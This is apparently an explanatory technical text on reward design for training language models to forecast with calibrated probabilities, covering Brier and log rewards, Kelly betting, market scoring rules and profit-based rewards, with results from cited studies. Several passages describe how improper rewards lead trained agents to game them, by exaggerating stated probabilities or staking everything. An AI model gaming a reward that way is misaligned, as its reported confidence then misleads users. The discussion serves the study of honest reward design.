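Even correctness plus Brier gives little reason to attempt a very hard question. At confidence c, a right answer earns only 2c more than a wrong one. At 5% confidence, that difference is 0.10, and an honest attempt earns 0.0025 on average, compared with 0 for "Unknown". Trying is still better, but random variation between samples can easily hide such a small advantage.

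This matters for open-ended forecasting, where even the best available guess is often unlikely to be right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B to give one answer and a probability, and compared three rewards on 207 validation questions.

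The rewards included the correctness reward and the RLCR reward, which the paper calls the "Brier score" although it already includes a point for being right. The paper's own proposal adds another correctness reward to RLCR, so a right answer counts twice. A model that answers and honestly reports its probability p of being right then receives p + p² on average. For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, this is 0.0525, or 21 times as much as under RLCR.

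The model trained with the RLCR reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding the correctness reward cut this to about 4% and raised accuracy, while the average RLCR score, Chandak and colleagues' measure of forecast quality, stayed the same. Training with the correctness reward alone produced a negative score, which is worse than stating 0% every time.

The many "Unknown" answers under RLCR are different from the gaming that Tan and colleagues observed, because an honest attempt earned a slightly higher reward than "Unknown" and training didn't find that advantage. A bonus for right answers increases the advantage without changing which confidence is best to report. A designer might still prefer plain RLCR if users have no use for a guess that is probably wrong. But a forecaster who names a candidate with a 5% chance tells the user more than one who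 says "Unknown".

For yes-or-no questions, Chandak and colleagues used the ordinary Brier reward, since the model only had to give the probability of "yes". They found that training on one kind of question did little for the other. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the model's average score on open-ended forecasts from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on the same number of yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They therefore trained the final model on both kinds, with the matching reward for each. On 302 later open-ended questions, it scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model.

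### Fixing the answer before training the confidence

A designer can also prevent gaming by using the confidence reward to train only the stated confidence, not the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer a question first, then treated the question and answer as a fixed prompt. The model added a confidence from 0 to 10, and the update applied only to the tokens that stated it. A deliberately wrong answer gains nothing because training never reinforces the choice of answer. The researchers could therefore use a clipped log reward without adding a separate reward for correctness.

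They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) without further training. They also compared it with a probe that estimates confidence from the model's internal state. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Method | TriviaQA | MedQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.346 / 0.586 | 0.448 / 0.508 | 0.282 / 0.543 |
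| Trained probe | 0.019 / 0.817 | 0.210 / 0.551 | 0.482 / 0.537 |
| Log reward on confidence | 0.023 / 0.859 | 0.115 / 0.665 | 0.293 / 0.639 |

The same weights produce the answer and the confidence, so an update to one could have affected the other, but accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training. The probe was as well calibrated as the trained model on familiar questions but transferred less well. On CommonsenseQA, training improved discrimination but not calibration.

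Damani and colleagues tried a similar method with the Brier reward, starting from their correctness-trained model and updating only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but calibration error was 0.08 and AUROC only 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that correctness training may have made the model a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got good results with a different model that had not had that correctness training, which is consistent with the first explanation.

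Training the confidence separately makes most sense when the model's answers are already good enough or when another method trains them. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach with a system that diagnoses abdominal diseases. The system learns which disease to name through supervised training on the correct diagnoses, and the log reward trains its confidence. It then uses that confidence to help decide whether to order another test or give a final diagnosis.

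### Several answers to one question

One answer with a confidence leaves out the alternatives. If a model gives a 40% probability to tuberculosis, a doctor also needs to know which diseases make up the other 60%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to sets of answers. The model reasons once and then lists K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is

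number of right answers − average of (confidence − outcome)² over the K answers

where each outcome is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A separate reward for following the format requires the answers to be different and, when only one can be right, their confidences to total no more than 100%.

The formula adds up the number of correct answers but averages the squared errors, so correctness counts for relatively more than in RLCR. When the model gives three answers, an answer given an honest confidence of 5% adds 0.05 − 0.0475/3 ≈ 0.034 to the expected reward, about 14 times what it would add alone under RLCR. This gives the model a clearer incentive to include unlikely answers.

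Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus, where several diagnoses can be correct), HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks (MBPP). The table compares three separate samples from a single-answer model, trained by ordinary RLCR, with three answers from one response by the multi-answer model. Each cell gives the single-answer model's result first. The accuracy and calibration figures use one answer per question, which for the multi-answer model is the first on its list.

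| Dataset | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | Its calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65 / 0.77 | 55% / 43% | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22 / 0.27 | 17% / 19% | 0.13 / 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.89 / 1.38 | 27% / 48% | 0.53 / 0.37 |

The multi-answer model found more correct answers on all three datasets. On DDXPlus it also used about 510 tokens per set instead of 1,378, because it didn't repeat the same reasoning for each answer. But its first diagnosis was correct less often, so a user who wants only one diagnosis would do better with the single-answer model.

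Calibration got much worse on HotpotQA. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Lower totals would have earned a higher reward, and the format allowed them. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes samples, and Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough to learn to give lower totals.

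## Rewarding the growth of a bankroll: Kelly betting

An agent can also show how likely it thinks an event is by how much it bets, if its reward is the logarithm of its wealth. A bet then works like a report under the log reward. If the reward is the wealth itself, the agent does best to stake everything it has, even when its advantage is slight, so the size of its bet doesn't show how likely it thinks the event is.

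The *market price* m is the cost of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so people read a price of 0.60 as a 60% chance. Bookmakers usually quote odds instead. At odds of b to 1, a winning bet earns a profit of b for each unit staked, which corresponds to a price of 1/(1 + b). Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a price of 0.50, and odds of 3 to 1 to 0.25. Someone who wants to bet against the event can buy the opposite contract, which costs 1 − m if the bookmaker takes no margin.

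### The stake that grows a bankroll fastest

Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction f of its current bankroll at even odds, again and again, on independent events that each have a chance p. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into a sum, so the expected growth per bet is

p · log(1 + f) + (1 − p) · log(1 − f)

The slope of expected log growth with respect to f is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 2p − 1. This value of f is the *Kelly stake*, which Kelly derived in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). For a 70% chance, it is 40% of the bankroll.

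| Stake | Expected wealth after one bet | Expected log growth per bet | Wealth after 70 wins and 30 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.08 | 0.061 | 432 |
| 40% | 1.16 | 0.082 | 3,745 |
| 80% | 1.32 | −0.071 | 0.0008 |
| 100% | 1.40 | −∞ | 0 |

Staking 80% of the bankroll raises expected wealth by 32% per bet, but the bankroll shrinks over time. Each loss leaves only a fifth of it, and the bettor needs about 2.7 wins to recover but averages only 2.3 wins per loss.

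At other prices, a stake of f buys f/m contracts. Wealth is then 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't, and the same calculation gives a stake of

(p − m)/(1 − m)

With a belief of 70% and a price of 0.60, the bettor should stake 25% of its bankroll. When the belief p is below the price m, the bettor should stake a fraction (m − p)/m of its bankroll on the opposite contract.

Kelly's argument for this stake is that in an endless series of bets, a gambler who uses it will eventually get ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The argument doesn't depend on how much the gambler values money. Kelly conceded that it fails if the game stops after a set number of bets. It also fails if the gambler can't reinvest his winnings, as in Kelly's example of a man whose wife allows him one dollar a week for betting. That man should put the whole dollar on the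 bet with the highest expected payoff.

### Log wealth is a log score

Substituting the Kelly stake into the formulas for wealth shows that the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. This result appears in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012).

The agent can reach the same wealth by splitting its whole bankroll in proportion to its report r, with r on "yes" and 1 − r on "no". The "yes" money buys r/m contracts and the "no" money buys (1 − r)/(1 − m), and one of the two sets pays out. At even odds, an agent that reports 70% puts 70% of its bankroll on "yes" and 30% on "no". The "no" bet cancels an equal amount of the "yes" bet, which leaves a net stake of 40%, the same as the Kelly stake.

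The logarithm of the agent's wealth is therefore

log r − log m if the event happens

log(1 − r) − log(1 − m) if it does not

The change in log wealth is the agent's log reward minus the log reward that the price would have earned as a forecast. The price's reward depends on the outcome, but the agent's report can't change it. Log wealth is therefore a strictly proper reward, and, as Kelly noted, the best way to split the bankroll is the same at every price.

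The table gives the expected log wealth of an agent that believes an event is 70% likely.

| Report | Price 0.50 | Price 0.60 | Price 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | −0.061 | 0.071 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.154 |
| 90% | −0.071 | −0.132 | 0.000 |

The price moves each column up or down, but the gaps between the rows stay the same. An agent that reports 90% at even odds makes the 80% bet from the earlier table.

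In GRPO, a group of forecasts of one event shares a price and an outcome, so subtracting the group's average reward removes the market price's contribution to the reward. If the program turns each report into a bet in this way, rewarding log wealth therefore trains the model exactly as the log reward does. As with the log reward, a report of 0% for an event that happens brings an infinite penalty, here because the agent goes bankrupt. Including the price makes the score easier to interpret, because zero means that the agent did no better than the market.

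*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test in which language models bet on a season of English football, expresses the bankroll's expected growth as the error in the market's probabilities minus the error in the agent's. Each error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities and the true ones, which is the expected log reward lost by stating the wrong probabilities. The bankroll is expected to grow if the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

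An agent can therefore bet on the right side and still lose. If the true chance is 70% and the price is 0.60, an agent that reports 80% is right to buy, but it stakes 50% of its bankroll when it should stake 25%, so its expected log growth is −0.007.

The same reward works over a series of bets. After each day of matches, Grady and colleagues reward the agent with the change in its log wealth. These changes add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial wealth, so the agent gets daily feedback while its objective for the season stays the same.

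The proof that log wealth is proper assumes that the agent can't move the odds. When forecasters bet against each other in a shared pool, their own bets affect the payouts. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* finds that the resulting score is not proper, although near-honest reporting can be an equilibrium.

### Rewarding expected wealth

Now suppose the reward is wealth itself. An agent that stakes a fraction f on "yes" has an expected wealth of

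1 + f · (p − m)/m

This is a straight line in f. If the belief is above the price, the line slopes upwards, so the best stake is 100%. If the belief is below the price, the best stake is 100% on "no". The bet therefore reveals only which side of the price the belief is on. At a price of 0.50, an agent that is 51% sure makes the same bet as one that is 99% sure.

With a 70% chance of winning each bet at even odds, an agent that always stakes everything has a 2.8% chance of surviving ten rounds. If it survives, it has 1,024 times its starting wealth, so its expected wealth is 28.9 times the start, compared with 4.4 times for a Kelly bettor. Judged by expected wealth, the agent that stakes everything is therefore better, even though it will almost certainly go bankrupt.

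Training an agent on its final profit over a long episode rewards this behaviour. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, using an agent that starts with 100 and chooses what share of its wealth to stake on each toss of a fair coin. Heads earns 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the most likely wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, as Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. The stake with the highest expected log growth is 25%.

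The researchers trained one agent on changes in wealth and another on changes in log wealth, using PPO for 100,000 episodes. They then ran each agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds.

| Training reward | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first agent lost nearly everything in a typical run. But its mean wealth over a million runs was about 48,000, higher than the other agent's, because a few extremely lucky runs raised the average. Training had found a policy with high expected wealth, which the reward encouraged.

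The log reward didn't train a perfect bettor either. A constant stake of 25% would give a median final wealth of about 50,000, nearly nine times the second agent's. Some agents trained on log wealth got stuck at a stake of zero.

Bankruptcy causes a further problem for training on log wealth, because one ruined run has a reward of minus infinity. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, handle this with a compromise between the two rewards. They use it to train language-model agents in trading simulations. If W is a run's final wealth divided by its starting wealth, the run counts in the update as

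(1/β) · (W^β / group average of W^β − 1)

As β approaches 0, this becomes log wealth minus the group's average. At β = 1, it is ordinary wealth compared with the group's average. A ruined run counts as −1/β, or about −3.9 at the chosen setting of β = 0.2582. These values had a rank correlation of 0.96 with log wealth, compared with 0.82 for ordinary GRPO.

The compromise still favours somewhat larger bets than the Kelly formula does. If the runs in a large group have independent outcomes, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of W^β. For a 70% chance at even odds, the best stake is then 52% instead of 40%, and working backwards from that stake with the Kelly formula gives a belief of 76%. The distortion mostly disappears when all the runs in a group bet on the same event and make similar bets, because dividing by the group's average then has nearly the same effect as taking logarithms.

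### Winning often and winning money

Odds separate two things that a hit rate mixes up, which are how often an agent's bets win and whether they were worth their price. Compare two sets of contracts:

| | Favourites | Long shots |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Share that win | 90% | 20% |
| Average profit per contract | −0.03 | +0.10 |
| Return on money spent | −3% | +100% |

A correctness reward would teach an agent to prefer favourites that win nine times out of ten over long shots that win one time in five, even though buying the favourites loses money and buying the long shots doubles the agent's money on average. A Kelly bettor who knew the true chances would stake 3.2% of its bankroll against each favourite and 11.1% on each long shot.

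These numbers are invented, and in real markets long shots are often bad value. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a US prediction market. They found that cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones earned small positive returns. Average losses were very large on contracts priced below 10 cents.

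The way a researcher averages bets can change whether long shots show a profit or a loss. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that long shots on Polymarket, another prediction market, lost money on average whether each contract or each dollar spent counted equally. The same purchases made money when each event, a group of related contracts, counted equally. A designer therefore can't tell whether an agent that buys long shots is making a mistake without comparing its beliefs with the prices of those contracts.

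### Fractional Kelly

Many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as half. At a 70% chance and even odds, half Kelly means staking 20% of the bankroll. That keeps about three quarters of full Kelly's log growth, 0.061 compared with 0.082. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) notes that betting a fraction of Kelly also makes large falls in wealth smaller.

The other reason for caution is that the bettor's own estimates may be wrong, and overconfidence loses more money here than timidity. If the true chance is 70% and the price is 0.50, a bettor who thinks the chance is 90% loses money over time, while one who thinks it is 50% doesn't bet.

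According to *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), the best fraction of Kelly for a bettor with small advantages is s²/(s² + τ²), where s² measures the size of the real advantages and τ² the size of the errors in estimating them. When the two are equal, half Kelly is best, and full Kelly has an expected log growth of zero.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction λ of Kelly is the same as betting full Kelly on a different belief:

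λ · p + (1 − λ) · m

At even odds, a half-Kelly bettor who believes 70% acts like a full-Kelly bettor who believes 60%. Half Kelly makes sense for someone who thinks the market price may reflect information they lack. But an honest forecaster should already have allowed for the noise in its own estimates and, if it can see the price, used it as evidence. Using half Kelly too would correct for the same error twice.

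Building the fraction into a training reward is also risky. Suppose a designer converts each report into a half-Kelly stake and rewards the resulting log wealth. An agent that believes 70% at a price of 0.50 maximizes its expected reward by staking 40% of its bankroll, which requires reporting 90%. At the same price, the best report for any belief of 75% or above is 100%. The designer should score reports at full Kelly during training and reduce the stakes only when real money is involved.

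### Curved payments and attitudes to risk

An agent rewarded for its wealth learns to stake everything, even though wealth is the exponential of log wealth, which is a strictly proper reward. MacKay notes that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper.

Suppose a designer wants positive rewards and sets the reward to the square root of 1 minus the Brier loss. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects a reward of 0.882 for reporting 70% and 0.884 for reporting 65%, and the best report is close to 65%. Taking the square root makes an improvement to a good score count for less than the same improvement to a bad one, so the forecaster gains by making its two possible scores more alike.

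Squaring the score has the opposite effect. If the reward is (1 − Brier loss)², a forecaster whose belief p is between one third and two thirds maximizes expected reward by reporting 3p − 1. A forecaster who believes 60% would report 80%, and one who believes 70% would report 100%. A designer who squares the score to reward excellent forecasts more strongly will train an overconfident model.

A risk-averse person values payments along a curve like the square root. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who receives 100 × (1 − Brier loss) and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% earns 75 for certain. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75 and so reports less confidence than they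 have.

A designer who knows how a person values money can correct for their attitude to risk by applying the inverse function to the payment. For example, someone who values money by its square root should receive (1 − Brier loss)². They then value the payment at 1 − Brier loss, so they do best by reporting their honest probability.

If the designer doesn't know the forecaster's attitude to risk, fixed payments can reveal very little about the forecaster's belief. Liu and Saona prove this for exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion. Apart from reports of exactly 0% or 100%, a rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion must either make payments that don't depend on the report, or pay a higher amount when the favoured outcome occurs and a lower amount otherwise. The second kind is essentially the correctness reward, and it reveals only which side of 50% the belief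 is on.

A lottery avoids this limit. Liu and Saona cite earlier work by Lambert showing that random payments of fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities. For example, the designer could pay a single prize with probability 1 minus the Brier loss. Everyone who wants the prize then tries to maximise their chance of winning it, whatever they think of risk. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has a 79% chance of winning by reporting 70%, and a lower chance with any other report.

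The lottery is unnecessary when training a model and would only add noise. The model's updates follow the average reward, so there is no risk aversion to correct unless the designer or the training algorithm applies a nonlinear transformation to the reward.

### Reading a belief back from a stake

If an agent has learned to bet the full Kelly stake, the designer can calculate its belief from its bet. At a price of m, staking a fraction f of the bankroll on the event implies a belief of m + f(1 − m), and staking f against it implies m(1 − f). At a price of 0.60, a bet of 25% on the event implies a belief of 70%, and the same bet against it implies 45%.

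This works only if the designer knows what fraction of Kelly the agent bets. At even odds, a stake of 20% of the bankroll could come from a belief of 60% at full Kelly, 70% at half Kelly or 90% at quarter Kelly. The agent must also hold the bet until the outcome. If it can sell earlier, its stake may reflect where it expects the price to go, even if it thinks that price will be wrong.

Limiting stakes prevents bankruptcy but hides differences between strong beliefs. A bettor who never stakes more than a fraction c of its wealth keeps at least 1 − c of it after each bet (*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, 2026). But with a limit of 10% at even odds, every belief of 55% or more leads to the same bet. Log wealth is then still a proper reward but no longer strictly proper, much like the log reward with clipped reports.

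With a bookmaker's margin, the two contracts cost more than 1 together, and a Kelly bettor's stakes no longer reveal beliefs close to the price. The bettor buys a contract only if it thinks that side's chance is above its price, so some beliefs lead to no bet. In an extreme example from *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024), "yes" costs 0.60 and "no" costs 0.70. A bettor who gives "yes" an 80% chance stakes 50% of its bankroll on "yes", one who gives it 20% stakes 33% on "no", and one who gives it between 30% and 60% stakes nothing. KellyBench's margin is about 5.3%, which on a two-way bet with equal prices would lead to no bet for beliefs between about 47% and 53%.

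An agent that has already bought enough contracts may place no new bet even though it still disagrees with the price. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the Kelly formula to this case by using everything the agent holds. The agent's belief is the price times the wealth it would have if the event happened, divided by the current market value of its holdings. For example, at a price of 0.50, an agent that would have 140 if the event happened and 60 if it didn't has holdings worth 100 and a belief of 70%.

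A designer who mainly wants the forecast can avoid these complications by asking the agent for a probability and having the scoring program place the bet. The program can divide an imaginary bankroll among the possible outcomes in proportion to their reported probabilities, with no margin built into the odds and no limit on stakes.

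## Rewarding trading profit against market prices

The money an agent makes trading on a prediction market already serves as a running score. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), language models trade real money on live markets, so they have to act on their beliefs instead of only stating probabilities. Profit would also be a convenient training reward, since it needs no scoring formula and the market price sets a demanding standard. But unlike the logarithm of wealth, profit in money is usually highest when the agent exaggerates its probabilities. How much exaggeration is profitable depends on how the market sets its prices.

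### Order books and market makers

The largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, use *order books*. Traders post offers to buy or sell a number of contracts at a stated price, and the exchange matches buyers with sellers. Suppose sellers offer 100 contracts at 0.60 and another 200 at 0.63. A trader who buys all 300 pays 60 + 126 = 186. At the quoted price of 0.60, the contracts would have cost 180, and the extra 6 is called *slippage*.

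An *automated market maker* is a program that quotes a price at all times and trades with anyone who accepts it. It raises the price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes how to build one from a scoring rule. A *market scoring rule* keeps one current probability, which anyone can change. Once the outcome is known, each person who changed the probability receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one they replaced.

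For example, suppose the rule is the log reward and the probability starts at 50%. Ann raises it to 60%, and then Ben raises it to 80%. If the event happens, Ann receives log 0.6 − log 0.5 = 0.18 and Ben receives 0.29. If it doesn't, Ann loses 0.22 and Ben loses 0.69. Ben's reward is his own score minus Ann's, which he can't change, so he expects to earn most by moving the probability to his honest belief.

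The amount the rule subtracts from Ben's payment is the amount it has already credited to Ann. The sponsor therefore pays only for the improvement from the first probability to the last, however many people take part. If the first probability is 50%, the sponsor can lose at most log 2, or about 0.69. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points out that the mechanism works as a simple scoring rule when only one person takes part.

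In *Designing Markets for Prediction*, Chen and Pennock (2010) warn that honest trading is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for someone who trades once. A trader who can come back later may push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and profit by correcting it.

The sponsor can also run the same mechanism by selling contracts instead of collecting probabilities. The sponsor multiplies all the scores by a number b, which determines how many contracts it takes to move the price. With b = 100, a trader who raises the price from 0.50 to 0.60 buys 40.5 contracts for 22.3 in total, or about 0.55 each. The trader gains 18.2 if the event happens and loses 22.3 if it doesn't, exactly 100 times Ann's payments.

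Order books have nevertheless replaced automated market makers on the big exchanges, and Polymarket switched after its launch. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) explains that every automated market needs its own subsidy, which is impractical for thousands of markets, and that its pricing formula can't react to news.

### Turning a scoring rule into a bet

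In an order book, traders decide for themselves how much to bet. Gu and colleagues derive a betting rule from the convex curve behind each proper scoring rule. The number of contracts to buy is the curve's slope at the forecast minus its slope at the market price. For the Brier reward on a yes-or-no event, with report r and market price m, this comes to

contracts = 2(r − m)

At a price of 0.50, a report of 60% buys 0.2 contracts and a report of 80% buys 0.6. A negative number means buying "no" contracts. The paper's main result is an identity for the profit from such a bet:

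profit = score gap + divergence − slippage

The *score gap* is the report's score minus the score that the market price would have earned as a forecast. The *divergence* measures how far the report is from the price, and for the Brier reward it is (r − m)². Without slippage, the identity for an outcome y is

2(r − m)(y − m) = [(m − y)² − (r − y)²] + (r − m)²

It holds for every outcome, so it also holds on average. The divergence is never negative, so a forecaster who scores better than the market on average will also make money on average, provided that slippage is no larger than the divergence. Gu and colleagues prove that essentially no other betting rule guarantees this, apart from trivial variations such as doubling every bet.

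For one yes-or-no contract, the guarantee is easy to achieve. If a forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the price, its forecast must be on the same side of the price as the true probability, so a bet of any size on that side is profitable on average. Over many events, the size of each bet matters. Suppose ten contracts all cost 0.50. On nine of them the forecaster predicts 55% when the true chance is 45%, and on the tenth it correctly predicts 90%. Its average Brier score is better than the market's, but buying one contract on each event loses 0.05 in expectation. The Brier-derived bets earn 0.275 in expectation, because they put much more money on the tenth event than on any of the others.

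Gu and colleagues also give an example in which a forecaster who is more accurate than the market loses money on average by Kelly betting. Three outcomes have market prices of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The forecaster gives them probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%, and their true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster and the market are both badly wrong, but the forecaster's total squared error is slightly lower, at 0.92 compared with 0.98. A Kelly bettor with the forecaster's beliefs gets back only 72% of its bankroll on average, while the Brier-derived bet makes an expected profit.

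The researchers blame Kelly's assumption that the forecast is correct. A more specific explanation is that Kelly betting corresponds to the log score. This forecaster has a much worse log score than the market because it gave 4% to an outcome with an 80% chance. A forecaster with a better expected log score than the market would have positive expected growth under Kelly, and therefore a positive expected profit. The example shows the risk of choosing forecasters by one score and sizing their bets by another.

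The opposite case, in which a forecaster is less accurate than the market but still profits, matters more for reward design. If the price is 0.50, the true chance is 60%, and the forecaster says 90%, its error is three times the market's, but each "yes" contract it buys earns 0.10 on average. With the Brier-derived bet, its score gap is −0.08 and its divergence is 0.16, so its expected profit is their sum, 0.08.

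### The most profitable report

Gu and colleagues show when profit is positive, but training pushes a model towards the report with the highest profit. They don't study training rewards, so the following is derived from their identity. Suppose a designer places the Brier-derived bet for the agent at a fixed price of 0.50, with no slippage, and uses the profit as the reward. The agent believes the event is 60% likely.

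| Report | Contracts bought | Expected score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.6 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 1.0 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The score gap is largest for the honest report, but expected profit keeps rising as the report increases to 100%. Each extra contract costs 0.50 and is worth 0.60 to the agent, so it expects to earn the most by buying as many as the formula allows. Profit is therefore an improper reward, even when a proper scoring rule sets the size of the bet.

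Subtracting the divergence from the profit restores the incentive to report honestly, because only the score gap remains. An automated market maker built from the same scoring rule does this through its prices. In the Brier version, the price rises linearly from 0.50 to the agent's report as the agent buys. An agent that reports 100% buys one contract at an average price of 0.75, which is 0.25 above the quoted price. That slippage equals the divergence, and the agent expects to lose 0.15. Gu and colleagues prove that the slippage and the divergence cancel in every automated market maker of this kind.

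In an order book, slippage depends on how many offers are near the current price. If slippage is always half the divergence, the best report for a belief of 60% is 70%. If it is twice the divergence, the best report is 55%. In a busy market where a small bet hardly moves the price, the best report is close to 100%. The same agent would learn to exaggerate by different amounts in different markets.

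Dividing profit by the money staked doesn't solve the problem. At a price of 0.50, an agent that believes 60% expects a 20% return on its stake whether it reports 51% or 100%, so it only has a reason to report a probability on the same side of the price as its belief. If the designer computes the return over a batch of contracts, the agent does best by betting only on the contract with the highest expected return and reporting the market price on all the others, whatever it believes.

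A designer who wants probabilities can use the Brier reward directly. Simulating trades and then subtracting the divergence gives the forecaster's Brier reward minus the market's, and the market's part doesn't affect training, just as with log wealth.

Prices can also replace outcomes in the reward, which is useful because many events take months to resolve. Gu and colleagues show that their identity still holds for a trader who sells at the next market price, with that price in place of the outcome. But an agent trained this way would learn to predict the next price instead of the event. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between outcome rewards and market-price rewards as a tradeoff between variance and bias. A price is less noisy than a result of 0 or 1, but any error in the price becomes an error in the training target.

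*Trading-R1* (2025) trains an agent with a market-based reward that doesn't elicit a probability. The agent chooses one of five actions, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and its reward depends on how the asset then performs relative to the wider market. This can teach an agent to trade, but a user can't tell from "strong buy" whether the agent assigns a gain a 60% or a 90% probability.

### Models that profited from worse forecasts

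Real models also make money without forecasting better than the market. Gu and colleagues collected 94,453 forecasts from 18 models on resolved Kalshi and Polymarket events, with at least 600 events for each model. They simulated the trades at the buying and selling prices at the time, assuming the bets didn't move those prices. The table shows the results of Brier-derived bets for six of the models, as percentages of the money staked. A letter after a model's name indicates the prompt used.

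| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

GPT-5.5 (B) had a worse Brier score than the market but returned 16.8%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 33.3%. Ten of the 18 models made a profit, but only five of those ten had a better Brier score than the market. Using profit to identify better forecasters than the market would therefore give the wrong answer for the other five. Among those five, only GPT-5.5 (B) has a return interval that excludes zero, so some of the other four models' profits may be luck.

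The identity also indicates that GPT-5.5 (B)'s forecasts tended to be on the right side of the price but too far from it. If each forecast had moved only 26% of the way from the price to the model's probability, the score gap would have been about +2.2 instead of −15.4. That percentage is the best one in hindsight, so the improvement on new events would probably be smaller. Still, the forecasts seem to have contained information that was missing from the price, although a user who took them at face value would have been misled.

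Return on stake can also vary greatly between equally accurate forecasters. Gu and colleagues constructed four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score on the same markets, all worse than the market. They differed in how far they strayed from the price and how often their large disagreements were right. With Brier-derived bets, they lost between 30% and 77% of the money they staked. The forecaster that stayed closest to the price lost the largest percentage, partly because it staked so little.

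For the five models with a positive score gap, the Brier-derived rule returned 20 to 30 percentage points more than betting the same amount on every market. It also beat the paper's version of Kelly betting by more than 90 points for 17 of the 18 models, but that comparison may be unfair because the paper sets the Kelly stake at |r − m|/(1 − m) whichever side the agent bets on, and allows borrowing when this exceeds the bankroll. With a market price m of 0.90 and a reported probability r of 50%, the formula stakes four times the bankroll against the event. The correct Kelly formula stakes 44% of the bankroll in this case, and never more than 100%.

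The researchers then tried their method with real money. Gemini 3 Pro started with $200 and traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, using a version of the Brier-derived rule that adjusted its holdings as prices changed. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and ended with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees.

One trade was in a market on whether the US president would sign an executive order in the week of April 19–25. The model bought "no" contracts at 0.37 because a widely reported order dated from April 18, the day before that week began. The president signed no order that week, and trading in this market earned $19.23 in total.

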